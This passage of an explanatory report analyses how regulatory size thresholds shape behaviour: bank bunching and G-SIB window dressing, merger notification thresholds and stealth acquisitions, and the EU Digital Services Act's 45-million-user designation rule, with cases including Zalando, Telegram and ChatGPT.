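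Such small costs can cause visible bunching because a bank loses little by staying slightly below its most profitable size. Suppose a bank would make the most money with $10.3 billion in assets, but only 0.2% less with $9.9 billion. A tax of 0.41% is then enough to keep it below the threshold.

Even so, the $10 billion estimate looks too low. For a bank of exactly that size, 0.41% of profits is about $656,000 a year. Research by Federal Reserve economists, cited by Liberty Street Economics, found that the debit fee cap alone cost banks above $10 billion a total of about $10 billion a year. Even if those banks had held $20 trillion in assets, more than the whole US banking industry held when the cap took effect in 2011, they would have lost an average of $5 million a year for every $10 billion in assets. Banks near the threshold may earn less than average from cards, but they would have to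 earn far less for the cap to cost them only $656,000 a year.

A likelier explanation is that banks cannot choose their size as freely as the model assumes. A bank cannot easily refuse deposits from good customers, and if it plans to cross the threshold in two years anyway, waiting saves it only two years of costs. Either effect would produce less bunching than the true cost warrants, as inertia did among Pakistani taxpayers. Alvero and colleagues are probably right that industry surveys overstate the burden, but their estimate is better read as a minimum.

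### Are smaller banks worth having?

This research gives critics of bank thresholds, such as Zywicki, several arguments. Thresholds hold back medium-sized banks whether or not those banks are risky. They push some into mergers, and in the case of the Community Reinvestment Act, they led banks to turn away the borrowers the law was meant to help. They may also favour the largest banks. When Alvero and colleagues simulated the banking market with and without Dodd-Frank, banks above $50 billion gained market share under the act, even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their size and fewer small banks opened.

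The main reply is that discouraging size may be desirable. The failure of a very large bank can endanger the financial system, and the bank's owners do not bear the full cost. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on size. On this view, a bank that stops growing at $249 billion in assets is doing roughly what the public would want.

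The argument for keeping banks small is much stronger at $250 billion than at $10 billion. Nobody regards a $10 billion bank as a danger to the financial system, as Liberty Street Economics acknowledges, so little is gained by keeping a bank at $9.9 billion. The $10 billion threshold also doesn't keep banks small for long, because they eventually cross it by merging.

The damage to the wider economy seems modest, however. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the output lost by firms that depend on bank loans is equivalent to a 0.02% tax on what they produce. Neither this figure nor the others include the public benefits, such as fewer bank failures and fairer treatment of customers. The figures therefore show that a sudden jump in duties is a wasteful way to regulate, but not that the duties aren't worth having.

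### How regulators score the largest banks

For the world's largest banks, the threshold applies to a score that combines many quantities. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, uses this score to identify global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. These banks must hold extra capital.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, explain the calculation. Regulators collect 13 indicators in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border activity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. Each category counts for 20%. On each indicator, the bank receives its share of the total for a sample of about 75 of the largest banks, so that

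score = 10,000 × Σ *w* (*x* / *X*),

where *x* is the bank's own figure, *X* is the total for the sample and *w* is the indicator's weight. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB, and its surcharge depends on its "bucket".

| Score | Surcharge, as % of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0 |
| 230–329 | 1.5 |
| 330–429 | 2.0 |
| 430–529 | 2.5 |
| 530–629 | 3.5 |

A bank's capital requirement jumps when its score moves it into a higher bucket. For example, a bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) needs another €5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

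Most of the indicators describe the bank only on the last day of its financial year, a date it knows in advance. Some are also easy to change quickly, such as the face value of the bank's over-the-counter derivatives (contracts traded privately with other parties), which has a weight of 6.67%. Suppose a bank has a tenth of the world total of these derivatives and an overall score of 240. The derivatives contribute 67 of those points. If the bank cut them by 20% for the last days of December and rebuilt the business in January, its score would fall by about 12 points. That would put it in the lower bucket and reduce its capital requirement by half a percentage point for a year.

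American G-SIBs also calculate a second score and must meet whichever surcharge is higher. The second score drops the category for hard-to-replace services and adds one for short-term market funding. It is usually the stricter score. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel rules.

### Do the rules cause the year-end dip?

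Large banks' derivatives fall at the end of most years and recover afterwards. This pattern alone does not prove window dressing, because trading slows over the holidays and other charges, such as some bank levies, also depend on year-end figures.

Naylor and colleagues use the buckets to separate these causes. A bank just below a threshold has much to gain from a lower score in December, while a bank in the middle of a bucket has almost nothing to gain. Holidays and levies should affect both. The data cover 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, including several years before the surcharge took effect in 2016. They compare the 15 banks that were usually no more than 40 points below a threshold with the other 55.

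Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. After that, the reductions among the 55 stayed about the same, while those among the 15 grew to more than 20% in 2019 and were still nearly 15% in 2021. After adjusting for size, capital, business model and country, the estimated effect of the rules was to add 8 percentage points to the year-end reduction among banks just below a threshold. These banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the effect was nearly €30 trillion, or about half of the total year-end fall. The other banks did not take up the business, so the whole market shrank.

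The euro amount may be too high. The paper's formula for the dip adds the fall from the third quarter to the rise in the following first quarter, and divides the sum by the average of those two quarters. A bank whose derivatives go from 100 to 90 and back to 100 therefore has a dip of 20%, although they fell by only 10%. This may be a misprint, but if the calculations used the formula as printed, the effect would be closer to €15 trillion. The finding that the rules explain about half of the fall would still hold, because the error would double both numbers.

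The way Naylor and colleagues chose the 15 banks may also inflate the estimate of 8 points. They classify banks by their scores, which window dressing lowers, so the group may contain the banks that do it most. But some of the 15 were not near a threshold every year and had no reason to shrink in those years, which would pull the estimate down. The gap between the groups was also no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021. The results for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds, point the same way but are weaker.

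Window dressing changes which banks face higher capital requirements. Research on EU banks cited by Naylor and colleagues estimates that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because their scores dipped at year-end, and three of them avoided G-SIB status altogether. Because the score measures each bank's share of a total, window dressing by some banks makes those that cannot shrink on demand look more important than they are.

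### The industry's reply

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight American G-SIBs, disputes that its members window-dress by lowering their G-SIB scores at year-end. It compared how their scores changed between the third and fourth quarters of each year from 2018 to 2023 with the same changes at 29 other large US banks, which are too far from G-SIB status to have a reason to window-dress. Scores rose in some cases and fell in others in both groups, with no obvious difference between them. The Forum suggests that tax planning and other year-end routines explain the falls.

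This comparison would probably miss window dressing even if it were common. It mixes G-SIBs that are close to a threshold with those that are not, although only those close to one have much to gain. It also uses the whole score, and derivatives are a small part of that. In the example above, a bank that cut its derivatives by a fifth would lower its score by only 5%, which is easy to overlook among the ordinary changes in eight banks' scores.

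A bank can hold down its score even in a year when the score rises, though the Forum also treats a rise as evidence that it didn't. For example, a growing bank whose score would have gone from 320 to 335 can hold it at 328 and avoid the higher bucket. Detecting this requires checking whether the score jumps again in the first quarter, but the Forum's comparison stops in December.

The Forum is right that a dip does not show a bank's motive and that calendar effects matter. Naylor and colleagues agree, and attribute about half of the fall to other causes. The Forum also complains that regulators ignored those causes, but this does not apply to their study, which compares banks near a threshold with banks far from it, before and after the rules. The study pools banks from many countries, so its average may not hold for each American bank, and eight banks are too few to settle that question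 with US data alone.

### Averaging over the year

The simplest remedy is to use a daily average over the year instead of a year-end figure. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 20% for the last five of 250 working days, its year-end figure falls by 20%, but its daily average falls by only 0.4%. To lower the average by 20%, it would have to hold 20% less in derivatives all year, and then it really would be less important. Monthly figures are easier to collect than daily ones but also easier to manipulate, because a bank could shrink at the end of every month.

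Experience with the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, suggests that averaging discourages banks from shrinking temporarily for reporting dates. EU banks could calculate the ratio from their quarter-end position, while some other countries required daily averages. According to research that Naylor and colleagues cite, EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. In 2019 the Basel Committee began to require banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions.

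Averaging does not remove the notches. A bank with a true average score of 231 could still cut its surcharge by 0.5 points by getting to 229, though it would have to shrink for much of the year. Narrower buckets would reduce that incentive. If the surcharge rose by 0.1 points for every 20 points of score, instead of 0.5 for every 100, the average slope would be the same but each jump would be a fifth as large.

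When it published the study in March 2024, the Basel Committee also proposed measuring the G-SIB indicators more often. The Federal Reserve had made its own proposal in 2023, but replaced it with a new one in March 2026. The new proposal would replace the year-end values of certain indicators with annual averages of daily or monthly values. It would also narrow the buckets for the second US score and adjust that score each year for economic growth.

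EconoTimes reported that Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the surcharge rules soon, but gave no date. Until the new rules take effect, most of an American G-SIB's score still depends on its balance sheet on 31 December.

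## What escapes review below merger notification thresholds?

A bank above a size threshold has extra duties for as long as it stays there. In merger law, a threshold mainly determines whether two firms must notify the government before completing a deal. Deals below the threshold are subject to the same competition law, but the authorities may never hear of them.

### What the parties must report

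The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition in the United States, whatever their size. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) describes how firms got around the ban by merging quickly and quietly. By the time the authorities noticed, the businesses were often too integrated to separate. Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, which requires advance notice of large deals.

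The buyer and the target each file a form with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce merger law. The form covers the terms of the deal and the firms' lines of business, and the firms must attach internal documents that discuss the deal's effect on competition. They then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale, according to the FTC's *Early Termination Notices*. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, and they can sue to block the deal. Firms reported 260 deals in November 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*).

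Deals worth less than $134 million are currently exempt from notification, and this threshold rises with national income. Wollmann explains in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that the threshold may be about four times as high if a target's assets are mainly patents and other intellectual property that its balance sheet leaves out.

An exempt deal can still be illegal. The agencies may investigate any merger, even after it closes, but they have to find out about it first.

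### What happened when Congress raised the threshold

In February 2001, Congress raised the main merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to test whether notification matters. The study divides about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 into those the change exempted and larger ones that firms still had to report. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives the yearly averages.

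| | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Still reportable, 1994–2000 | Still reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |

Before the change, the agencies investigated 7.5% of the smaller deals. Afterwards they investigated 0.75%, a fall of 90%. The rate for larger deals barely changed, from 19% to 20%. The 0.75% rate is based on a rough estimate of 12 investigations. Wollmann had no count of FTC investigations outside the notification system, and so doubled the Justice Department's count. But even if the true number were 40, the rate would have fallen by two-thirds.

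Firms responded to the lack of scrutiny. Agencies are most likely to challenge a horizontal merger, in which the buyer and the target are in the same industry, so competitors had the most to gain from the exemption. Wollmann compared the change in horizontal mergers with the change in other mergers, first among newly exempt deals and then among larger ones. The comparison with other mergers accounts for the end of the 1990s merger boom, and the comparison with larger deals accounts for anything that affected horizontal mergers of every size.

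In a version of the analysis that excludes deals above $150 million, horizontal mergers rose by 20% relative to other mergers in the newly exempt group and fell by less than 1% in the group that still had to report. Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to weaker deterrence. Competitors who expect an investigation often don't propose a merger, and the higher threshold removed that expectation.

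The appendix also puts the rise at 324 extra horizontal mergers a year, which looks too high. The sample contains only about 570 newly exempt horizontal mergers a year, so a rise of a fifth would be closer to 100. The larger number comes from comparing absolute counts of horizontal and other mergers. The others were about twice as common, so they lost more deals when the boom ended, and the comparison attributes part of that difference to the law. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the change concentrated more than $50 billion of output over ten years. This estimate uses the 324 figure, and with 100 mergers a year it would be about $15 billion.

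However, the study leaves out deals whose price the parties kept private, which are the majority. Lawyers warn clients that announcing an exempt deal may attract the agencies' attention. Wollmann later found that horizontal mergers with undisclosed prices also rose sharply after 2001, relative to other undisclosed deals. In *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, Barrios and Wollmann (2022) estimate that listed US companies made $2.3 trillion of undisclosed acquisitions between 2002 and 2016.

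### Do the extra mergers do harm?

More mergers between competitors need not be bad for customers. In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) points out that firms may have made more small acquisitions because they faced less paperwork and delay, or because they no longer feared that the agencies would block a harmless deal by mistake. The agencies also blocked too few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 after it, to show whether they stopped fewer harmful ones.

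Stapp also objects to the industry codes that Wollmann used to identify competitors. A code may cover a whole national industry, while two funeral homes compete only if they are in the same town. Mixing real competitors with firms that never compete should make the law's effect harder to detect, but it does mean that nobody knows how many of the extra mergers removed a real competitor.

Wollmann's dialysis study shows much of what escapes review in one industry. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so clinics compete with others nearby. Medicare, the public health insurer, largely sets the price, so clinics attract patients through the quality of their care. A clinic is worth $3 million to $5 million, and for most of the study period a company could buy a dozen or more without notifying anyone.

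About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and firms had to report only around half of these sales. Wollmann calculated how much each sale would raise the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' market shares, measured in percentage points. If a town's two clinics each have half the patients, merging them adds 2 × 50 × 50, or 5,000 points.

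In nearly 90% of cases where firms had to report a deal that would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced them to sell the clinic involved. It almost never did so when the deal was exempt from reporting, even if the result was a local monopoly.

Patients did worse after exempt deals that greatly increased concentration. The yearly survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients who were hospitalized rose 4 points from 64%. Wollmann's earlier draft found no link between predicted concentration and quality among reported deals, as one would expect if the FTC had stopped the harmful ones.

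In a 2026 summary of the study, Wollmann estimates that making all of these mergers reportable would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits, mainly from longer lives, for $10 million in agency costs. The estimate leaves out the firms' own costs, but even at $100,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt clinic sales, those would total only $200 million. Wollmann also suggests a simpler form for small deals, which would cost less than lowering the threshold and requiring the full form.

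Mahajan, Rubli and Garrido (2026), in *The Effects of Dialysis Firm Consolidation on Patient Health*, also found that mergers did net harm, but their account of the harm differs from Wollmann's. They compared counties that had one of 856 mergers with counties that had none. In the year of a merger, clinics closed, patients missed about 5% of their sessions and deaths rose by 4%. Hospital admissions fell over the following years, whereas Wollmann found that they rose. Mahajan and colleagues valued the lives lost at about $3.5 billion and the later savings at $0.7 billion. Changes in concentration did not predict the effect on patients.

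Part of the disagreement may come from pooling exempt and reported mergers, since the FTC had already removed the worst overlaps from the reported ones. But if clinic closures cause the deaths, the FTC would miss some harmful deals even if every merger were reported, because it screens deals by market share.

Dialysis is also an unusual industry, with tiny markets and customers who can die if quality drops. Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann then worked, described the harm from small mergers in other sectors as an open question. But evidence from anaesthesia also suggests harm. *Painful Bargaining* (Asil, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) studied investors who bought up anaesthesia practices one at a time, and found that prices rose sharply as they acquired practices that competed with each other. Buying practices one at a time makes it easy to stay under a threshold that applies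 to each deal separately.

In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied purchases of listed companies across most of the economy. After merging, firms whose deals fell just below the threshold cut research spending and patented less than firms whose deals fell just above it. Their competitors' share prices also rose more when the deal was announced. That rise is hard to reconcile with Stapp's more innocent explanations, because an efficient merger should take business away from competitors.

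It is less clear why notification would make so much difference to these deals. In 2020, the agencies investigated only about 8% of reported deals near the threshold, and buyers of listed companies did not seem to avoid crossing it. Aggarwal and Baxamusa suggest that firms behave better after filing because they expect the agencies to keep monitoring them. Their data show the fall in research but not any continued monitoring.

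### Deals priced just below the line

The bunching estimator works badly at $50 million because negotiators like round numbers. Wollmann's data contain 293 deals at exactly that price, but only 12 in the $200,000 range just below it and 19 in the range just above. Indexation has since reduced the problem, because few people would settle on a price just under $53.1 million, the 2005 threshold, unless they were trying to avoid notification.

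*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied drug companies that bought firms with experimental drugs. Buyers were more likely to drop a drug if it would have competed with one of their own. Deals with this kind of overlap bunched just below the notification threshold, while other drug deals did not. If buyers had only wanted to avoid paperwork, both groups would have bunched there.

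Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found similar bunching among purchases of private companies in many industries, followed by higher prices and profits. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no bunching among purchases of listed companies. A private company's owner can accept a lower price in return for a seat on the board or a generous employment contract. A listed company has a public share price and usually needs its shareholders to approve the sale, so side payments are harder to arrange.

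Lawyers and economists disagree about whether pricing a deal this way is legal. Wollmann's appendix describes manipulating a deal's value as explicitly forbidden. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that companies may choose a price below the threshold even if their only purpose is to avoid filing, because they have not bought more than the threshold amount. This seems right for a genuine discount, but the argument is much weaker if the buyer makes up the difference through the founder's salary, since the true price is then above the threshold.

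### Rule 801.90 and the Groq deal

The FTC's Rule 801.90 requires the agencies to disregard any device that firms use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and to apply the act to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer describes the main cases, in which investors in the 1980s secretly had an investment bank buy and hold some of the shares they wanted in a company. Neither party's holding crossed the threshold on its own, but the investor had the right to buy the bank's shares later. Donald Trump was among the investors who settled, paying $750,000.

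In 2016, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical equipment business before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options on the business, and a company created for the deal held the voting shares until the authorities approved the sale. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each in civil penalties. FTC staff then explained that a deal structure is an avoidance device if the benefit that motivates it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing.

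A recent deal by Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is a harder case. In December 2025, Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up whose chips run AI models, and hired Groq's founder and other key staff. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while HSF Kramer gives it as $20 billion. Either figure is more than 100 times the threshold. But the threshold applies only to purchases of shares, assets and similar interests. FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and hiring people doesn't count either, so the deal's size under the act was zero.

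The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review. The price is some evidence that it did. Investors had valued all of Groq at about $7 billion, according to *规避反垄断审查？*, a report by 许 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia paid more than twice that for a licence that Groq can also sell to others, which suggests that it was buying more than the licence. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argue that Groq will fall behind without its engineers, and that its technology will then be worth less to anyone else.

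HSF Kramer replies that the deal has none of the features of the earlier cases, since nobody held shares on Nvidia's behalf and no later step completed a hidden purchase. Groq still runs a cloud computing business. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, also notes that antitrust law mostly concerns who controls a company, and a licence of this kind gives Nvidia no control over Groq. But even HSF Kramer accepts that the licence might in practice have been exclusive if Groq had closed after granting it.

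The FTC staff's test depends on Nvidia's motive, which emails or board papers could establish. The investigators would still have to show that the licence and the hiring amounted to an acquisition. As of September 2026, they had reached no conclusion. They could seek a fine but would probably not try to undo the deal, according to the *New York Times* report that Reuters summarises. At the 2021 penalty rate of about $42,000 a day, a year-long violation would cost Nvidia about $15 million, or less than 0.1% of the deal's price.

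### Calling in deals below the threshold

A call-in power lets a regulator review a deal that falls below the notification threshold. The American agencies have always had a similar power, since they can challenge any merger. The dialysis study shows that such a power achieves little when nobody tells the regulator about the deals. It is more useful against deals that make the news, such as when a large company pays a high price for a start-up with little revenue.

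Purchases of start-ups are a particular problem in the European Union, where the main thresholds are based on revenue instead of the deal's price. In 2020, Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay more than $7 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no revenue in Europe, so the deal fell below the thresholds of the EU and of all its member states.

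The European Commission reviewed Illumina's purchase of Grail even though it fell below the notification thresholds. It used Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, which allows member states to refer a deal to the Commission if it affects trade between them and threatens competition. In March 2021, the Commission began encouraging referrals of deals too small for the states' own merger laws. France referred the Grail deal, and five other countries joined the referral. Illumina completed the purchase during the review. The Commission banned the deal in 2022, fined Illumina €432 million for not waiting and ordered it to sell Grail.

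In September 2024, in *Illumina v Commission*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal, because a member state cannot refer a merger that its own law does not allow it to examine. The court reasoned that thresholds exist to give firms certainty, and that the parties to a deal must be able to work out easily whether they need approval and from whom. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but Illumina had already spun off Grail that June.

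The court had left another route open in its 2023 *Towercast* judgment. TDF, France's main operator of television transmitters, had bought a small competitor in a deal below every threshold, and another competitor, Towercast, complained. The court held that a national authority can examine such a deal after completion as a possible abuse of a dominant position. This route is narrow, because the buyer must already be dominant and the purchase must substantially impede competition. It also leaves the authority having to separate two firms that have already merged, which advance notice was meant to avoid.

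National call-in laws offer a broader solution. By the time of the *Illumina* ruling, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden had one, and the ruling gave other governments a reason to adopt one. Italy's competition authority can demand notification up to six months after a deal closes if it sees a concrete risk to competition. The firms must also be fairly large, for example with combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion.

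Italy used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips. The companies announced the deal in April 2024, and it fell below the EU and Italian notification thresholds. Italy called it in and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the case in October. The review delayed the deal but didn't change it, because the Commission found that customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software and approved the deal without conditions in December.

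Nvidia sued in 2025 to annul the Commission's decision to take the case. It argues that the referral created the same uncertainty that the court condemned in *Illumina*. The Commission answers that Italy, unlike France in the Grail case, had jurisdiction under its own law. The Commission has the better case on the wording of the *Illumina* judgment, but the judgment's reasoning favours Nvidia, because a firm cannot calculate in advance whether an official will see a risk to competition.

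Regulators have used these powers sparingly, as far as the numbers are known. Between March 2021 and the *Illumina* judgment, the Commission accepted only three referrals of deals below national thresholds. But a call-in power creates uncertainty even for firms whose deals nobody reviews. A buyer in Italy cannot be sure a purchase is safe from review until six months after closing, and a cautious buyer may brief several national authorities beforehand or delay closing until they reply. Time limits and minimum revenues for the buyer reduce this burden but do not remove it.

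Germany and Austria chose a more predictable remedy in 2017. They added thresholds based on deal price, €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria, which apply when the target does significant business in the country. A firm can check for itself whether a deal meets the threshold, but it can also set the price just below it.

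## How does the EU count users to find very large platforms?

The EU's Digital Services Act identifies very large platforms by how many people use them, and each platform does its own count. Unlike the price of a merger, which both sides know, this number isn't known exactly, because many visitors never log in and some use several devices.

According to the European Commission, online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU and update it at least every six months. The figure is an average over six months, which makes it difficult to lower temporarily around the reporting date. If the average reaches 45 million, the Commission must designate the service as "very large", and the service then has four months to comply with the extra duties. EU legislators chose 45 million because it was 10% of the EU's population.

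The EU General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) lists those duties. Besides dealing with risks and paying for an audit, the company must offer a version of each recommender system that does not profile users. It must also keep a public archive of its advertisements, open some of its data to researchers, set up a compliance unit, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. All these duties begin at 45 million users, so the act creates a notch.

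On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's list contained 25 very large platforms and three very large search engines. A service can leave the list. The Commission designated Stripchat, a pornography site, in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025, after finding that it had fewer than 45 million users. Stripchat's extra duties stopped four months later.

### Who is a user?

The act counts everyone who sees a platform's content, including people who never click, comment or buy. It lets the Commission write binding rules on how to count them, but the Commission has issued only non-binding guidance, in 2023.

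Platforms therefore use different methods. AliExpress' *Average Monthly Active Recipients* (2023) gives a figure of 135.9 million, which includes visitors the company cannot track, some of whom it may have counted twice. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, just above the threshold, and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. One person can make many visits, so adding the two numbers would not give a count of users.

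The counting method determined whether Zalando, a German online fashion shop, was designated a very large platform. Zalando sells its own stock, but outside sellers also use its site through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes Zalando an online platform, because the act defines a platform as a service that stores and displays information from other people. About 83 million people a month used the whole site. Zalando used the Partner Programme's share of sales to estimate that about 30 million of them counted as users of the platform part. The Commission counted all 83 million and designated Zalando in April 2023.

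Zalando challenged its designation and lost in September 2025, for reasons summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). The relevant users were people who had seen information from outside sellers, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando could not separate these people from the rest. When it and an outside seller offered the same item, they shared a product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat every visitor as having seen an outside seller's information.

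A rough calculation supports the court's distrust of the lower figure. Thirty million is 36% of 83 million, so assume that 36% of product pages carried information from outside sellers and that visitors chose pages at random. A visitor who looked at two pages would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.64²) of seeing at least one of them. If every visitor looked at two pages, about 49 million people would have seen outside sellers' information, and if every visitor looked at five, about 74 million would have. These numbers are probably too high, because shoppers return to favourite brands. But 30 million would be right only if most visitors looked at a single page, or if the same minority of shoppers looked at nearly all the outside sellers' products.

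The judgment puts the burden of separating users on the company. If Zalando had found a reliable way to identify people who saw only its own products, it could have left them out of its user count. This gives platforms a reason to keep good records. In France, by contrast, workers have to prove that their employer has reached 50 employees.

Zalando also complained that the lack of a common method leads to inconsistent application of the law, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*. The court answered that the act makes each company responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not undercount its users. The law firm A&L Goodbody's analysis, *Zalando v Commission* (2025), adds that the court blamed some of the inconsistency on other companies' failure to follow the act.

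That answer is reasonable for a platform with 83 million visitors, but less satisfactory for one with about 45 million, where two defensible counting methods could give opposite results. Binding rules on counting would help, but A&L Goodbody expects the judgment to reduce the pressure on the Commission to write them. Zalando said it would appeal. It now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, and the Commission still lists it as a very large platform.

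### Why the court accepted size as a proxy for risk

Amazon argued in a separate case that the threshold itself was unlawful, at least for online marketplaces, but did not dispute its user numbers. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025.

Amazon's first argument was that marketplaces could not create "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they are independent of each other. A bank's failure can spread to other banks because they do business with each other. The General Court of the European Union replied that "systemic" in this act refers to risks to society as a whole, which a platform can create by reaching a large part of the population.

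Amazon also argued that its reviews and advertisements mostly concern products, and so pose little risk to elections or public debate. The court pointed out that Amazon's advertising terms ban political and religious content, which suggested that such content could appear. Amazon accepted that marketplaces might carry illegal products but thought small ones more likely to do so, since large ones have a reputation to protect. The court answered that a dangerous product can reach more people on a site with more users.

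This reasoning is a stronger case for regulating Amazon than for exempting smaller marketplaces. Nine sites with 5 million users each, and no users in common, reach as many people as one site with 45 million. If Amazon is right that small sites are more careless, the nine together would do more harm than the one, yet none of them would have the extra duties. The best argument for exempting them is Bradford's point about fixed costs, since nine audits cost much more than one.

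Amazon's last argument was that legislators could have used a less blunt test, either by having the Commission judge each platform's effect on society or by using a rebuttable presumption, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. Amazon said the extra work would have been manageable because designation affects so few platforms. This is a fair point, because the economic case for a numerical rule is weaker when it applies to few firms. But the Commission had considered such criteria before proposing the act and concluded that judging platforms case by case would be slower, more expensive and less certain. The court agreed that case-by-case assessment would delay the duties and take resources away from enforcing them.

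The judges asked only whether the legislators' choice was "manifestly inappropriate". They therefore decided that the EU may use 45 million users as a proxy for risk, but did not decide whether it is the best one available.

### Telegram's missing number

The burden of proof helped the Commission against Zalando because the total of 83 million users was known, but it helps less when a company gives no total.

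Telegram, a messaging app that also has large public channels, reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech rules* (2024). In August 2024, when the next figure was due, Telegram said only that "some non-essential elements" of its services might qualify as online platforms, and that these had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users (quoted in The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels*).

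The Commission asked Telegram for a precise figure, and officials argued that leaving it out breached the act, according to Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also began its own estimate. An independent count could provide a check on Telegram's figure, as social security records did for French firms, but it is much harder to produce because no government keeps a register of people who read Telegram channels.

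Belgium supervises Telegram because the company's legal representative is there. In August 2024, the Belgian regulator told Euronews (2024) that different ways of counting gave different numbers, but that it had received none above 45 million. Belgium was slow to organise its supervision. It completed the regulator's formal appointment only in January 2025, according to BIPT's *Aggregated Annual Activity Report on the DSA for Belgium in 2025*.

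The inquiry had not led to a designation by November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in February 2025 that Telegram was not on the Commission's list. In December 2025, Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, demanded that the Commission add Telegram and cited an independent count that put it clearly above the threshold, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. Estonia's regulator still expected to work with Belgium on concerns about Telegram in 2026 (TTJA, 2026).

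A law that relies on companies to count their own users needs at least a number that somebody can check, and Telegram's is still not public after two years of inquiry. Telegram may be below 45 million. Its change from "41 million" to "significantly fewer than 45 million" could reflect a narrower view of which parts of the app count, rather than a loss of users. A vague statement also does not prove that a company is close to the threshold. Discord, another chat service, reports only that its number is "well below 45 million".

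### Services that are only partly platforms

Telegram's argument about "non-essential elements" depends on a real distinction in the act. Public posts count towards the threshold, but private messages do not.

The Commission applied this distinction to Meta's WhatsApp. Most people use WhatsApp for private messages and calls, but its Channels feature lets organisations and individuals post updates to a wide audience. Channels had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). The Commission designated WhatsApp on 26 January 2026 based on that number alone. Meta had until mid-May to comply, and private messaging stayed outside the definition of an online platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026).

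ChatGPT was harder to classify. It can answer a question by searching the web, as a search engine does, or draft an email without searching. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes user numbers only for "ChatGPT search", its online search features.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
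| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first user figure for ChatGPT above the threshold, 120.4 million, was public by 21 October 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine more than ten months later, on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

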